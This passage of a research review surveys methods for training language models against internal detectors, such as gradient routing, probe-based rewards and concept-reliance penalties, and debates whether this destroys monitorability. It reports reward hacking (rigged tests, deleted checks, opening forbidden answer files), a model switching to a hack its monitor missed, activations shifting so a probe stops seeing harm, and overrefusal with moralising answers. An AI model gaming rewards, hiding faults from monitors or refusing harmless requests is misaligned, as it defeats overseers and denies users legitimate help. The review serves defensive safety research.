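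Their main RL experiment used Qwen3-8B and arithmetic puzzles in which the model submits a solution and the code that tests it. The model can cheat by writing a test that always passes, by deleting the check that it used each number once, or by substituting an easier puzzle. The monitor detects only the first trick. A penalty eliminated that trick, but the model then deleted the check in about 26% of its answers, and a developer who relied on the monitor would have thought it was honest. With routing, the model cheated in up to 38% of answers during training. After the researchers removed the adapter, it cheated in 1.6%, compared with 4.7% for the starting model. It also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than the starting model in a version where cheating was impossible.

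Inoculation prompting and preventative steering reduced cheating less than routing did here, but inoculation prompting did as well as routing when only half of the puzzles allowed cheating.

Absorption may not explain these results. Since nothing discouraged the easy hack, the model kept using it and never took up the others, so there was little undetected hacking for the removable adapter to absorb. In some of the toy tasks, the model did use undetected hacks throughout training and removal still worked, so something else must contribute. The removable adapter may act like an inoculation prompt by making hacks likely enough that the other weights have little to learn from them. Shilov and colleagues had found more direct evidence of absorption, since Spanish text mainly updated the Spanish region even when no masking was applied. Ward and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in their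 toy tasks but did not find a strong one.

They also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on records of other models' coding work, half of which contained reward hacking. Only a fifth of the hacking records had labels. They tested the resulting models on 99 new tasks with a prompt that told them to hack. The routed model never did, while the model before fine-tuning and one trained on perfectly filtered data each hacked in roughly 30% of the tasks. A model trained with the same adapters but no routing hacked in about 80%. Without the prompt, models trained with most methods rarely hacked, and the differences were too small to interpret. Each result comes from a single training run, and developers do not always want a model that ignores an explicit instruction.

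Routing can fail if the model starts hacking in every answer, because it then produces no honest answers to learn from. A penalty would work better in that case. Useful skills can also end up in the removable adapter and be lost when it is taken out. In the toy tasks, routing often left the model worse at the intended task than a penalty did.

### What developers have to know beforehand

Gradient routing does not require developers to know how a fault works or where it would normally form. Experiments by Hase and colleagues suggested that locating a fact in a finished model is little help in deciding where to edit it. Routing avoids that search because developers choose the location before training. But they need to know which examples carry the fault, or at least enough of them for absorption to draw what the model learns from the others into the same location.

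Some faults don't come from particular examples that could be labeled. OLMo 3 picked up sycophancy from Dolci, for instance, but no particular pairs in Dolci were responsible for it.

In other cases, a model learns both the flaw and the intended skill from the same examples. Suppose engineers route every X-ray with a drain to a removable region of the classifier. In the toy archive, these are also the only images of collapsed lungs, so the region would learn about both, and deleting it would leave a classifier that has never learned from a collapsed lung. Routing could help only if the archive also had X-rays of untreated patients with collapsed lungs, so that the remaining weights could learn from those.

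Goodfire's pirate text is slightly easier to handle because a mask can apply to single tokens. Developers could limit updates from "matey" to the removable region and let the number tokens update all parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed their language models by token and found it surprisingly effective, but they expect some problems to require context as well, since a flattering answer, for example, may not contain any flattering words.

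Interpretability could help with the labelling, because a probe might flag examples that a text search would miss. Ward and colleagues also mention a blog post describing an attempt to avoid labels by using steering vectors to set up the two adapters.

The function also has to be separable from the model's other capabilities. Much of what someone needs to know to build a biological weapon is ordinary biology, and Cloud and colleagues accept that removing the dangerous knowledge may unavoidably damage the rest. They argue only that routing could make this trade-off less severe. Even a clean separation might not last. Roland and colleagues separated their subjects in pretraining and do not know whether later instruction tuning or RL would preserve the separation.

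## Using an internal detector as part of the reward

Filtering and gradient routing both start from a dataset that developers can search for the fault. But in RL the model writes its own training data, and a fault such as reward hacking may first appear halfway through a run. Developers can run an internal detector on every answer the model writes and lower the reward when it detects the fault. Bhalla and colleagues had already found that lowering the reward for a concept was one of their most consistent interventions in preference training.

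### How the score changes what the model learns

At each step the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the task's own check gives each answer a reward r. A probe or concept direction then reads the activations for each answer and produces a score s, which is higher the more of the unwanted concept it finds. The update uses

r′ = r − λs

in place of r, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

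Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of RL, raises the probability of answers whose reward is above the average for their prompt and lowers the probability of the rest. Suppose an answer that cheats on a puzzle gets a reward of 1.0, while an honest one needs a second attempt and gets 0.9. The average is 0.95, so training makes cheating more likely. If the detector scores the cheating answer 1 and the honest one −1, subtracting λ = 0.4 times these scores changes the rewards to 0.6 and 1.3, and training makes the honest answer more likely. The penalty applies to what the answers contain (expression), not to what the model relied on to produce them.

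Developers can also use the detector to reward a concept they want. If no program can check the answers, the detector can supply the whole reward.

### Where the score comes from

The detector can read the activations of the model in training or those of a frozen copy that processes the same text. To see why this matters, write p(y) for the probability of an answer y and s(y) for its score. Training tries to lower the average score, Σ p(y)s(y), and by the product rule its gradient is

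Σ s(y)∇p(y) + Σ p(y)∇s(y)

The left-hand sum changes which answers the model writes, while the right-hand sum changes a given answer's score by changing the activations the model computes for it.

With a frozen copy, the right-hand sum is zero because the copy's activations do not depend on the weights being trained. Developers who score the current model can drop that sum by treating the score as a fixed number during backpropagation. The activations may still drift as the weights change, but no gradient pushes them away from the detector. If developers let the gradient flow through the score, training can change both the answers and the activations.

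Suppose a model gives a harmful answer half the time and a harmless one otherwise. The detector scores the harmful answer 3 and the harmless one −1, so the average is 1. Training can lower the average to −1 by making the model always give the harmless answer. If the gradient flows through the score, training can also lower it to −1 by shifting the activations for the harmful answer until the detector scores that answer −1 too, while the model still gives it half the time.

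Libon, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. They backpropagated through a probe to try to remove harmful behavior from Mistral 7B Instruct, which has no safety mechanism of its own, and from a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct with its refusals removed. When the probe's weights stayed fixed, its loss fell to zero, but the models' harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Updating the probe after every training step, so that it tracked the changing activations, reduced harmfulness substantially with little loss of general ability.

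But a probe for harm does not specify what a good answer looks like. The trained Llama model answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial by describing a "bomb" as a delicious dish and giving a recipe for chicken fajitas. In the versions the researchers selected, at most 1% of answers to harmful requests were explicit refusals, and many were broken text, particularly from Mistral. The lack of refusals did make the models harder to turn harmful by deleting the refusal direction. That edit raised harmfulness from 0.09 to 0.76 in ordinary Llama 3 but by at most 0.07 in the probe-trained models.

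Libon and colleagues had better results with honesty. They trained Qwen3-14B against probes for deception and tested whether the model contradicted its stated beliefs under pressure from a prompt. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, and its answers stayed coherent and relevant.

### Rewarding corrections of false claims

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used a frozen copy to reduce hallucination in Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google. A long answer from this model contains about 64 checkable claims, so checking every claim during RL would be very expensive. The researchers instead had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, label data in advance. It checked nearly 5 million of Gemma's claims and found 23% unsupported. It also graded about 660,000 of Gemma's attempts to correct or withdraw an unsupported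 claim.

The researchers trained four probes on these labels. One finds the claims in a text, another estimates whether a claim is false, and the other two grade corrections and retractions. Training then worked as follows:

1. Gemma answers a question, and the probes flag claims that are probably false.
2. In a separate context, Gemma receives a flagged claim and decides whether to maintain, correct or retract it. It makes 32 attempts for each claim.
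3. A grading probe reads each attempt through the frozen copy. Its estimate of the probability that the attempt succeeded becomes the reward.
4. The frozen Gemma also judges the text. An illegible attempt earns −0.2 and a vague one earns nothing.

Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so the researchers capped the reward at 0.65 for a retraction and 0.95 for a correction. They also adjusted the retraction reward during training, aiming for three corrections for every two retractions.

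Prasad and colleagues report that the complete system reduced hallucination by 58%. Their counts, averaged over three training runs, show where the reduction came from.

| Stage | False claims per answer | Contribution to the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model on its own | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained model, with corrections inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
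| The same, not counting claims that the corrections resolve | 7.4 | 13 points |

Only the 10 points come from a change in what the model writes by itself. That change was a side effect, since the reward applied only to the corrections. The trained model made as many claims as before, so it had not simply become vaguer, and it scored about the same on standard benchmarks.

The other 48 points depend on running the probes whenever the model is in use. Most of them come from the model making fewer false claims in the rest of an answer once a correction appears in it, perhaps because the correction prompts it to be careful. This happens without any training. The original Gemma made about 31% fewer errors with the same probes and its own corrections inserted. RL therefore added roughly 27 points, a small part of which came from generating 32 corrections for each claim and using the best one.

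Other ways of using the same information did worse. SFT on the graded corrections and retractions, in a single run, gave a 39% reduction with the probes running and none without them. In an earlier version of the project, the researchers used Gemma's own written ratings of its corrections as the reward, and the model hallucinated more. To compare the two kinds of score directly, they had the untrained model write 256 corrections for each claim. Selecting corrections with the probes resolved nearly 15 percentage points more of the false claims than selecting them by Gemma's ratings. Gemma's activations evidently contained information about the quality of a correction that was missing from its ratings.

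The probes were also far cheaper to run than a model with web search. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800 with the probes, whereas the search fees alone for Gemini would have been about $344,000. This comparison leaves out the cost of the labels for the probes. Gemini supplied both those labels and the final evaluation, so any systematic mistakes it makes would affect both. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand to guard against this.

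The probes wrongly flagged about one true claim per answer. Gemma maintained 29% to 44% of these claims before training but almost none afterwards, probably because the reward never gave credit for maintaining a claim. In about 3% of answers, a bad correction also disrupted the rest of the text. For example, when a user asked about the Supreme Court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model discussed it, wrote that it knew of no such case, and then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had written.

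### A puzzle with a forbidden answer file

Fel and colleagues compared all three ways of computing the score on a reward hack. They trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. In the prompt, they gave the model a range containing the target and told it not to open a file that held the exact number. A correct expression earned 1.0 on the first attempt, 0.9 on the second, and slightly less for each further attempt. The target was always the lowest number in the range, though they didn't tell the model this. The model could therefore earn the full reward by opening the file or by noticing the pattern.

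The researchers computed directions for cheating in two ways. They trained a probe on the untrained model's permitted and forbidden actions in the puzzle, and took the difference of means between honest and cheating solutions to unrelated software tasks. An answer's score was its highest value along the direction at any token, relative to the other answers in its group of 32. The frozen scorer was Qwen3.6-35B, a separate model larger than the one in training, with its own direction.

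Ordinary GRPO raised the share of attempts in which the model opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. Penalising a random direction made no difference. All the detector-based rewards suppressed the cheating within about ten updates, and by the end of training the model solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles without opening the file. These figures are averages over three runs with different random seeds. The researchers also tried discarding all attempts in which the model had opened the file before computing each update, but this worked in only one run out of three. Discarding these attempts removes the reward for cheating but does not make cheating less likely, which may be why the method was unreliable.

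The honest solutions also relied partly on a shortcut, since the model could count on the target being the lowest number in the range. This made the test easier, because the penalty only had to make cheating earn less than another strategy that earned the full reward. The test also had only one forbidden trick, whereas the model that Ward and colleagues penalised could switch to a trick their monitor missed.

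The effect carried over to a different task. Fel and colleagues gave the trained models 512 chess puzzles without further training, and put the best move in another forbidden file. The original model opened the file in 30% of the puzzles and solved 26% honestly. After ordinary GRPO on the number puzzle, it opened the file in 99% and solved 1% honestly. The models trained with a detector opened it in at most 0.4%. They solved 48% to 60% honestly when the detector's score had come from their own activations, and 71% when it had come from the separate frozen model.

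However, the two tasks are similar, as both consist of a puzzle and a file that the prompt forbids the model to open. A simple program can also check whether a model has opened a file, so developers could penalise this hack without a detector. The researchers did not include such a penalty among their baselines. A direction computed from software tasks worked on number puzzles, which is more promising because it suggests developers may not need labelled examples of every hack in advance.

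### A reward made entirely of a harmfulness score

The number puzzle had its own reward, which trained the model to keep solving puzzles. In another experiment, Fel and colleagues used the detector's score as the only reward. They took the two models and the training prompts from the study by Libon and colleagues, computed the difference-of-means direction between harmful and safe answers, and rewarded the models for scoring low along it. A KL penalty kept the models close to their original behaviour.

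To decide which words to discourage, they blamed each token for the harm that came after it:

G_t = s_t + γs_{t+1} + γ²s_{t+2} + …

where s_t is the harmfulness score at token t and γ, which is less than 1, reduces the weight of later tokens. If γ is 0.5 and the next three scores are 0, 2 and 4, the current token's share of the blame is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, although its own score is zero. Looking only 1 to 10 tokens ahead worked best. When the calculation looked about 100 tokens ahead, it spread the blame over the whole opening of an answer.

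The table gives the results for Mistral. In the third column, the researchers forced each answer to begin as if the model had agreed to the harmful request. RAFT repeatedly trains the model on the least harmful of its own answers. For DPO and RAFT, a separate model judged harmfulness from the text.

| Training signal | Harmfulness | Harmfulness after a forced opening | Safe prompts answered | Safe prompts answered, new set |
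|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.81 | 98% | 91% |
| DPO | 0.25 | 0.55 | 92% | 91% |
| RAFT | 0.27 | 0.74 | 94% | 86% |
| Updated probe, with gradient through the score | 0.16 | 0.21 | 98% | 91% |
| Concept direction, current model, no gradient | 0.01 | 0.05 | 80% | 72% |
| Concept direction, frozen copy | 0.01 | 0.04 | 80% | 67% |

Harmfulness in the Llama model also fell from 0.71 to 0.01 with the frozen copy, compared with 0.19 when the gradient flowed through the probe. That design also made the original probe a much less reliable detector.

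The concept direction did better than a probe even when both read the frozen copy. After a forced opening, harmfulness was 0.04 for Mistral and 0.02 for Llama with the direction, but at least 0.31 with any of the probes. Fel and colleagues suggest that a reward should track how activations change as an answer becomes more harmful. A probe learns whatever best separates the two groups of examples, which may not be that change.

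The training also made the models refuse more harmless requests. With the frozen copy, they refused 14% to 20% of safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. These figures somewhat understate the problem, because the researchers had selected, from each training run, the least harmful version that still answered at least 80% of those prompts and kept 95% of its general ability. On safe prompts that weren't used in the selection, Mistral left 33% unanswered and Llama 19%, compared with 9% and 11% before training.

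The table also makes the comparison between methods look more certain than it is. Each setting had only one run, and the concept-direction reward had more settings to tune than the probe. At the strength Libon and colleagues had used, the probe reduced harmfulness to between 0.05 and 0.07 after 50 updates, but the models then answered only 36% to 52% of safe prompts. Both methods can therefore reach low harmfulness by making the model refuse too much, though the concept direction reached lower harmfulness before refusals became that common.

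### What happens when training continues

A frozen copy prevents the model from lowering its score by changing the activations that the detector reads, but the model still controls the text. Fel and colleagues continued training Mistral for 400 updates and Llama for 1,000. Harmfulness stayed at 0.01, but the answers to harmful prompts grew to the maximum length of 256 tokens and filled with moralising or strings of refusals. Asked for a defamatory article about a president, Mistral wrote that it was "committed to engaging in legal behavior that is ethical" and urged everyone to do what is right. By then Mistral answered only 40% of safe prompts and Llama 58%. Long training with the gradient flowing through the probe also ruined the text, and Mistral answered the same request with fragments of words.

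A reward for harmlessness alone does nothing to keep refusals short and polite. The KL penalty was supposed to prevent this drift, but it was too weak for runs of this length. Developers could strengthen it, limit the length of answers, or stop training early. Whichever they chose, they would also have to read the answers and test the model on safe requests, because the harmfulness score remained excellent throughout.

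A detector-based reward also works only if the fault appears in the answers it scores. The Dolci preference data made OLMo 3 more sycophantic, although hardly any of the responses in the data were sycophantic. When Fel and colleagues penalised sycophancy in the reward while training on these data, this had about the same effect as lowering the learning rate. The model became less sycophantic only to the extent that it also learned less of everything else.

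## Penalising what a decision depends on

When a fault hardly appears in the training responses, as with OLMo 3's sycophancy, developers can instead penalise the model's reliance on a concept, which is how much its decision would change if that concept changed. This requires access to the model's own computation.

### Containing a concept and relying on it

A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a bomb relies on the harmfulness of the request, yet its answer contains nothing harmful. Developers would want the chatbot not to express harm, but if they forbade it to rely on harmfulness, it could no longer refuse. A model that screens job applications will probably have each applicant's gender in its activations, because the application mentions it, but the score need not depend on gender. Developers would want to prevent that dependence, and it would hardly matter whether the activations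 contained gender.

Fel and colleagues point out that another model can usually judge expression by reading the output, whereas reliance concerns how the model gets from the concept to the output. A judge model that sees one application and its score can't tell whether gender affected the score. One could change the applicant's gender and compare the two scores, but few concepts are so easy to change in the input. They therefore look at changes to the concept in the activations.

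### How the penalty works

They split the network at one layer. The earlier layers (the encoder) turn an input into activations z, and the later layers (the readout) turn z into a score s(z), such as a classifier's score for "collapsed lung". With v as a concept direction of length 1, training minimises

L = R + λ E[ν(z, v)²]

where R is the ordinary task loss, E is the average over training examples, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and ν measures how much the score relies on the concept. In the gradient version,

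ν = ∇s(z) · v

which is how fast the score changes as the activations move along v. The gradient-times-input version multiplies this by how far the activations already lie along v:

ν = (∇s(z) · v)(z · v)

This approximates how much the concept contributes to that example's score. Other versions compare the scores before and after a change. "Noise" adds a random amount of v, and "shuffle" replaces an example's position along v with another example's.

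In the toy X-ray classifier, the score is a × lung + b × drain. The activations are z = (lung, drain), and the drain direction is v = (0, 1). The gradient of the score is (a, b), so the gradient version gives ν = b. The drain signal is always +3 or −3, so the gradient-times-input version gives ν = ±3b.

Suppose the task is to score +1 for a collapsed lung and −1 for a healthy one. A classifier with a = 0.1 and b = 0.3 does this perfectly on the training images, since 0.1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1, and so does one with a = 1 and b = 0. R is zero for both. The squared penalty is 0.09 for the first classifier, which uses the drain (0.81 with gradient times input), and zero for the second, which ignores it, so even a small λ is enough to favour the second. For an untreated patient with a collapsed lung, the first classifier gives 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 and the second gives +1.

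The concept direction v can combine several coordinates. For a linear score w · z, moving the activations a distance t along v changes the score by t(w · v). If v = (0.6, 0.8) and w = (4, −3), the readout uses both coordinates, but w · v = 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so moving along v doesn't change the score. If w = (4, −2), then w · v = 0.8, and each unit moved along v adds 0.8 to the score. The penalty is therefore zero exactly when w · v = 0, as long as the activations vary along v. Fel and colleagues prove that this holds for every version of the penalty on a linear readout. They also prove that if some best solution to the task doesn't depend on the concept, all the versions lead to the same solutions.

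Real networks have no such guarantee. A gradient describes only small changes, so a nonlinear score could be flat around the training activations and still change further along v. The penalty also adds some computation because training has to differentiate a derivative, which usually requires a second backward pass, though Fel and colleagues give the code for it in a few lines.

### From pixels to concepts

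The idea goes back to Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. One of their motivating cases resembles the chest drain. A model for pneumonia patients had learned that asthma lowered the risk of readmission, because the patients with asthma in its data had received better care. Ross and colleagues wanted experts to be able to mark the parts of an input that should not matter. They added a term to the loss for each example:

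λ₁ Σ_d (A_d × ∂/∂x_d Σ_k log p_k)²

Here x_d is one number in the input, such as the brightness of a pixel. A_d is 1 if an expert has marked that number as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and p_k is the probability the network gives to class k. The method penalises large gradients in irrelevant places rather than requiring them in relevant ones, because an example far from the decision boundary should have small gradients everywhere, and nobody knows in advance how large the relevant gradients should be.

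They tested this on images of handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner. The shade of the patch revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network got 55% of the test images right, compared with 96% when it was trained and tested on digits without patches. Penalising reliance on the patches overcame the problem. The researchers could have deleted the patches, but they preferred a soft penalty because an expert's markings may be imprecise. Not every example needs to be marked. In a simpler test with coloured squares, marking 50 examples, or 0.2% of the data, was enough to make the network switch rules, as long as every training batch included some of them.

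Marking pixels is laborious for a drain, because its position differs in every X-ray, and impossible for sycophancy, which is not a feature of an image. Later methods therefore penalised the model's sensitivity to directions in its activations. *From Hope to Safety* (2023) penalises the gradient along a concept direction instead of the gradient at marked pixels. *Concept Distillation* (2023) penalises the cosine of the angle between the concept direction and the gradient of the loss. It uses the cosine's absolute value because training could otherwise push the model into the opposite bias.

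Fel and colleagues use the gradient of the score because a penalty on the size of the loss gradient can be zero even when the model relies on the wrong feature. With a squared-error loss, the gradient of the loss is the error times the gradient of the score. The toy classifier with a = 0.1 and b = 0.3 makes no errors on the training images, so its loss gradient and the penalty are both zero, although it relies mostly on the drain. Fel and colleagues say that Ross and colleagues' method has this flaw too. But the formula above adds up the log probabilities of all the classes, and the gradient of that sum does not generally vanish when the network is confident and correct.

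### Birds on the wrong background

Fel and colleagues first tested the penalty on Waterbirds, a standard set of images made by pasting birds onto photographs of land or water. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In their version, all 2,066 training images show waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, so a model can classify them all correctly from the background alone. The test set has 256 other birds, each shown on both backgrounds. The researchers report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird type and background, which is low for a model that relies on the background.

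To find the background direction, they pasted each of 64 birds onto both backgrounds and averaged the difference in activations. This didn't require bird labels, but it did require images that break the link between bird and background, which the training set lacked. They recomputed the direction every 100 steps because the encoder, as it learns, can shift the background to a direction the penalty doesn't cover.

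With all the weights of the vision model DINOv2 trainable, ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%. The penalties at the last layer raised it to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the version. These figures are averages over three runs. Visualisations of what most strongly activates the classifier changed from showing branches and water to showing birds.

The comparison with deletion is closer. The researchers also tried three methods that remove the background from the activations, including the kind of projection that CAFT uses. When they froze the encoder and trained only the readout, deletion was about as accurate as the penalties, which all exceeded 94%. The penalties' advantage there was that the original detector could still detect the background. At a middle layer of the trainable model, the penalties were more accurate than deletion, at 85.9% to 93.8%.

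A penalty can also depend on context. Fel and colleagues multiplied it by 1 when a chosen SAE feature was active and by 0 otherwise, which let them write rules such as "rely on the tongue when it is visible, otherwise on the ears" for a classifier of spaniels. Another rule required a golf-ball classifier to rely on the tee if the image had one. With this rule applied, covering the tee lowered the classifier's score by about 27%, while covering the ball lowered it by only about 7%. These rules have little practical use, but they show that developers can specify more than a blanket ban without anyone annotating each image.

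### Chest drains in real X-rays

The drain problem also exists in real archives. Fel and colleagues used CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, and selected 1,152 for training. Half showed a collapsed lung and a drain, and half showed neither. The test set had 100 patients, 25 for each of the four combinations of collapsed lung and drain. They used a linear readout on a frozen encoder, RAD-DINO, which was made for X-rays.

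The readout had a worst-group accuracy of 33.3% after ordinary training and 56.0% after training on data balanced between the four groups. With a drain direction computed from annotated images, both the penalties and the deletion methods made up most of that difference.

They then asked whether an AI agent could find the fault by itself. They trained an SAE with 12,288 features on the encoder's activations and kept the 120 features most closely associated with the collapsed-lung label. For each feature, Claude Opus 5.5 saw the five X-rays that activated it most, with the active regions highlighted, and rated from 0 to 10 how likely it was to be a spurious cue. In one version of the prompt, they told Claude that every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain. In the other, they didn't mention drains and asked only for cues that are not evidence of a collapsed lung.

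The informed agent picked 24 features and the uninformed one 38, with 18 in common. Both found drains. The uninformed agent also found heart-monitor leads, text printed on the image, and image borders.

The researchers used the chosen features to sort 600 other X-rays by whether they had the suspect cues, then paired those with and without the cues to compute a direction. A single direction worked less well than a set of eight, perhaps because drains vary in position and angle or because there were several cues to cover. With the larger sets, the gradient and gradient-times-input penalties worked as well as or better than training on balanced data.

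The agents saw no drain labels, but the experiment still used them. The researchers had already balanced the 600 X-rays for drains, and they chose the penalty strength and other settings by worst-group accuracy on another 100 labelled patients. "Exceeded" also means little here, because each group had only 25 test patients, so a single patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points. And 56% is a poor result for any group in a two-way choice. The penalty made the classifier about as accurate as balanced training did, but both results were far too poor for hospital use.

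### Sycophancy in OLMo

Blank and colleagues had found that the sycophancy OLMo 3 picked up during DPO persisted through the RL stage that followed, so DPO was the stage to change. Here the score s is the preference margin, which measures how much more the model favours the chosen response than the rejected one. Penalising the margin's reliance on the sycophancy direction pushes the model to learn the preferences in the data without using that direction.

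Fel and colleagues computed that direction in several ways and compared the results by steering the SFT model with each. The most effective direction came from pairs of replies to the same challenge, one in which the model gave in (e.g. "You're right, I apologize for the mistake") and one in which it disagreed. Steering along it could vary the share of changed answers from 0% to 90%. Replies consisting only of an answer letter gave a weaker direction, as did the difference between the models before and after DPO, which Blank and colleagues had used. Computing that difference also requires a complete DPO run first.

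In the run that Fel and colleagues document most fully, they trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 124,942 of Dolci's delta-learning pairs. They applied the gradient-times-input penalty at layer 17 of 32 and recomputed the direction every 10 steps. They computed the direction from 4,706 conversations in which the SFT model had answered a question correctly and was then challenged, giving in 2,217 times and holding firm 2,489 times.

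Across the tests, gradient times input kept sycophancy close to its level before DPO, while average scores on six benchmarks rose about as much as with ordinary DPO. Preventative steering along the same direction also helped, though less. Data filtering, inoculation prompting and the penalty on the reward did no better than a lower learning rate. Gradient times input also worked on OLMo 2 13B and OLMo 3 32B, with values of λ between 0.1 and 1. The result for the largest model is the least certain because ordinary DPO raised its sycophancy less.

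Other versions of the penalty, including noise and shuffle, worked on the birds but failed on OLMo. The theory for linear readouts does not predict this. Fel and colleagues suspect that the failed versions need some trace of the behaviour in the data, while gradient times input and steering strongly change the direction of the update itself. They did not test this explanation, so a developer fixing a different fault would have to try several versions.

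To find where in the network the penalty had its effect, they replaced some layers of the ordinary DPO model with the same layers from the penalised model. Replacing five consecutive layers just below the penalty recovered about three quarters of the reduction in sycophancy and kept the benchmark average within 0.6 points of ordinary DPO's. Replacing a single layer recovered at most 20% of the reduction, and replacing layers above the penalty recovered none.

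Both the direction and the test came from multiple-choice questions followed by a challenge, so the penalty may have had no effect on flattery or on a model's praise for a user's theory of physics.

### Why a good detector can be a poor target

Fel and colleagues' doubts about probes as rewards also apply to penalties. A penalty needs the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. *From Hope to Safety* had already noted that this can differ from the direction that best detects the concept.

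Suppose a drain raises one activation by 4 and another by 1. The first activation also varies for other reasons, with a variance of 16, while the second is steadier, with a variance of 0.25. The best linear probe weights each activation by its shift divided by its variance, which gives 4/16 = 0.25 and 1/0.25 = 4. The probe's direction is therefore (1, 16), which suits detection because the second activation is the more reliable sign of a drain. The difference of means is (4, 1).

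Suppose the readout has weights (1, −0.0625). Moving along the probe's direction doesn't change its score, since 1 × 1 − 0.0625 × 16 = 0, so a penalty along that direction would be zero. But a drain still raises the score by 4 × 1 − 1 × 0.0625 ≈ 3.94. Penalising the difference of means would prevent this. That penalty is zero for a readout with weights (1, −4), and a drain changes that readout's score by 4 − 4 = 0.

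The bird experiments support this. With a frozen encoder and the gradient-times-input penalty, the difference of means gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90%, while the direction of an ordinary (logistic) probe fitted on the same images gave about 80%. Fel and colleagues also tried a range of directions between the one that best predicts the concept and the one along which the activations vary most. Among the directions from the best predictor to the difference of means, the best predictor gave the lowest accuracy, at 61% to 63%. The difference of means was among a broad range of directions that worked about equally well. SAEs have one set of weights for detecting a feature and another for writing it back into the activations, and by the same reasoning a penalty should use the weights that write the feature.

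The difference of means has a weakness too, because it picks up anything else that differs between the two groups of examples. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) describes how concept directions become entangled when the concepts are correlated in the data. In the toy archive, images with a drain have activations (1, 3) and images without one have (−1, −3), so the difference of means points along (1, 3) and includes the lung signal. To ignore that direction, the classifier would need a + 3b = 0. But a + 3b is also the score of every treated patient, so the classifier would give all its training images a score of zero. This is why Fel and colleagues pasted each bird onto both backgrounds and balanced the X-rays for collapsed lungs before computing the drain direction.

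### Choosing a layer and naming the concept

The penalty's effect also depends on the layer where it is applied. An early layer may not represent the concept yet, and by a late layer the network may have merged it with the evidence it is supposed to use. In the bird experiment, penalties at the last layer did better than penalties at a middle one. For sycophancy, steering can help choose the layer, since a layer where steering strongly changes the behaviour is a plausible place for a penalty. Neither experiment gives a general rule, and choosing both the layer and λ requires some test examples in which relying on the concept would give the wrong answer.

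Someone also has to name the concept to penalise. The agent found image borders and monitor leads without being told about drains, which suggests that part of this work can be automated, at least where a person or a model can recognise a spurious cue by looking at it. Ross and colleagues had proposed a method for cases where nobody knows what to forbid. They train a model, find the inputs it relies on most, and penalise those inputs while training another model, which has to find a different rule. They repeat this until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing, and an expert then chooses among the models. On their coloured squares, which had two valid rules, the first two models found one each and the third did no better than guessing. A language model could have far more than two ways to satisfy its training data, and each would need a training run and an expert who could judge the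 rule from its explanation.

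## Whether a detector still works after it has been used in training

Developers who have trained a model against a detector will usually want to run the detector again on the finished model. Suppose the hospital's engineers train a new classifier against a drain probe, and afterwards the probe finds hardly any sign of drains. The classifier may have stopped responding to drains, or it may still respond to them through activations that the probe no longer recognises. The probe gives the same reading in both cases, so the engineers can no longer use it to tell which happened.

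The second case is roughly what happened in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, where the fixed harmfulness probe stopped detecting harm while the models still complied with many harmful requests.

### The argument for keeping internals out of training

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), stated the objection in a 2022 essay, a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster. In MIRI's later edition, *AGI Ruin*, one entry reads, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Yudkowsky argues that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

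In March 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI on the blog thezvi, turned this into a rule. He wants developers to train a model only on its output, and not on what they find by analysing how the model produced it, because they need that analysis to find out when the model is misbehaving. He calls training on the analysis "the most forbidden technique".

A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda's defence of such research, explained why internals might deserve more protection than behaviour. Developers who train on a model's behaviour can still check its written reasoning, and if they train on the reasoning too, they can still check the activations. If they also train on the activations, they have nothing deeper to check. If they then see no bad behaviour, the obvious possibility is that the activations have become misleading as well.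 On this view, only a detector that was kept out of training gives any assurance.

Another commenter, on a different post, put the trade-off into a formula. Suppose that ordinary training produces a sound model 60% of the time, a faulty model that the detector catches 30% of the time, and a faulty model that it misses 10% of the time. If developers discard every model the detector catches and train again, the one they finally release is faulty with probability

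0.1 / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 14%

If they train against the detector instead, it no longer catches anything. Suppose this training removes the fault in most of the 30% but only hides it in a fraction f. The released model is then faulty with probability 0.1 + 0.3f, which is below 14% only if f is less than 1/7.

The formula simplifies a great deal. It treats every training run as an independent draw and ignores the cost of discarded runs. A reply in the same thread also pointed out that real models tend to misbehave some of the time, rather than always or never. But the formula does show that a detector used only for testing affects which faults survive, since discarding models raised the share with a hidden fault from 10% to 14%. The result also depends heavily on whether another detector can still find the faults that training has hidden. If one can, developers may get the benefit of the training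 and keep most of their ability to check for faults.

### The arguments for studying it anyway

Nanda points out that all training optimises some proxy for good behaviour, and that developers accept this when the proxy is the model's output. Whether training on a model's internals is any different is an empirical question. Internals may be the better proxy for some requirements, such as that a model acted for the right reasons, or that it would have done the same if it had not known it was being watched. Nanda also doubts that there is yet much of a detector to protect from training: "We don't have lie detectors that I trust".

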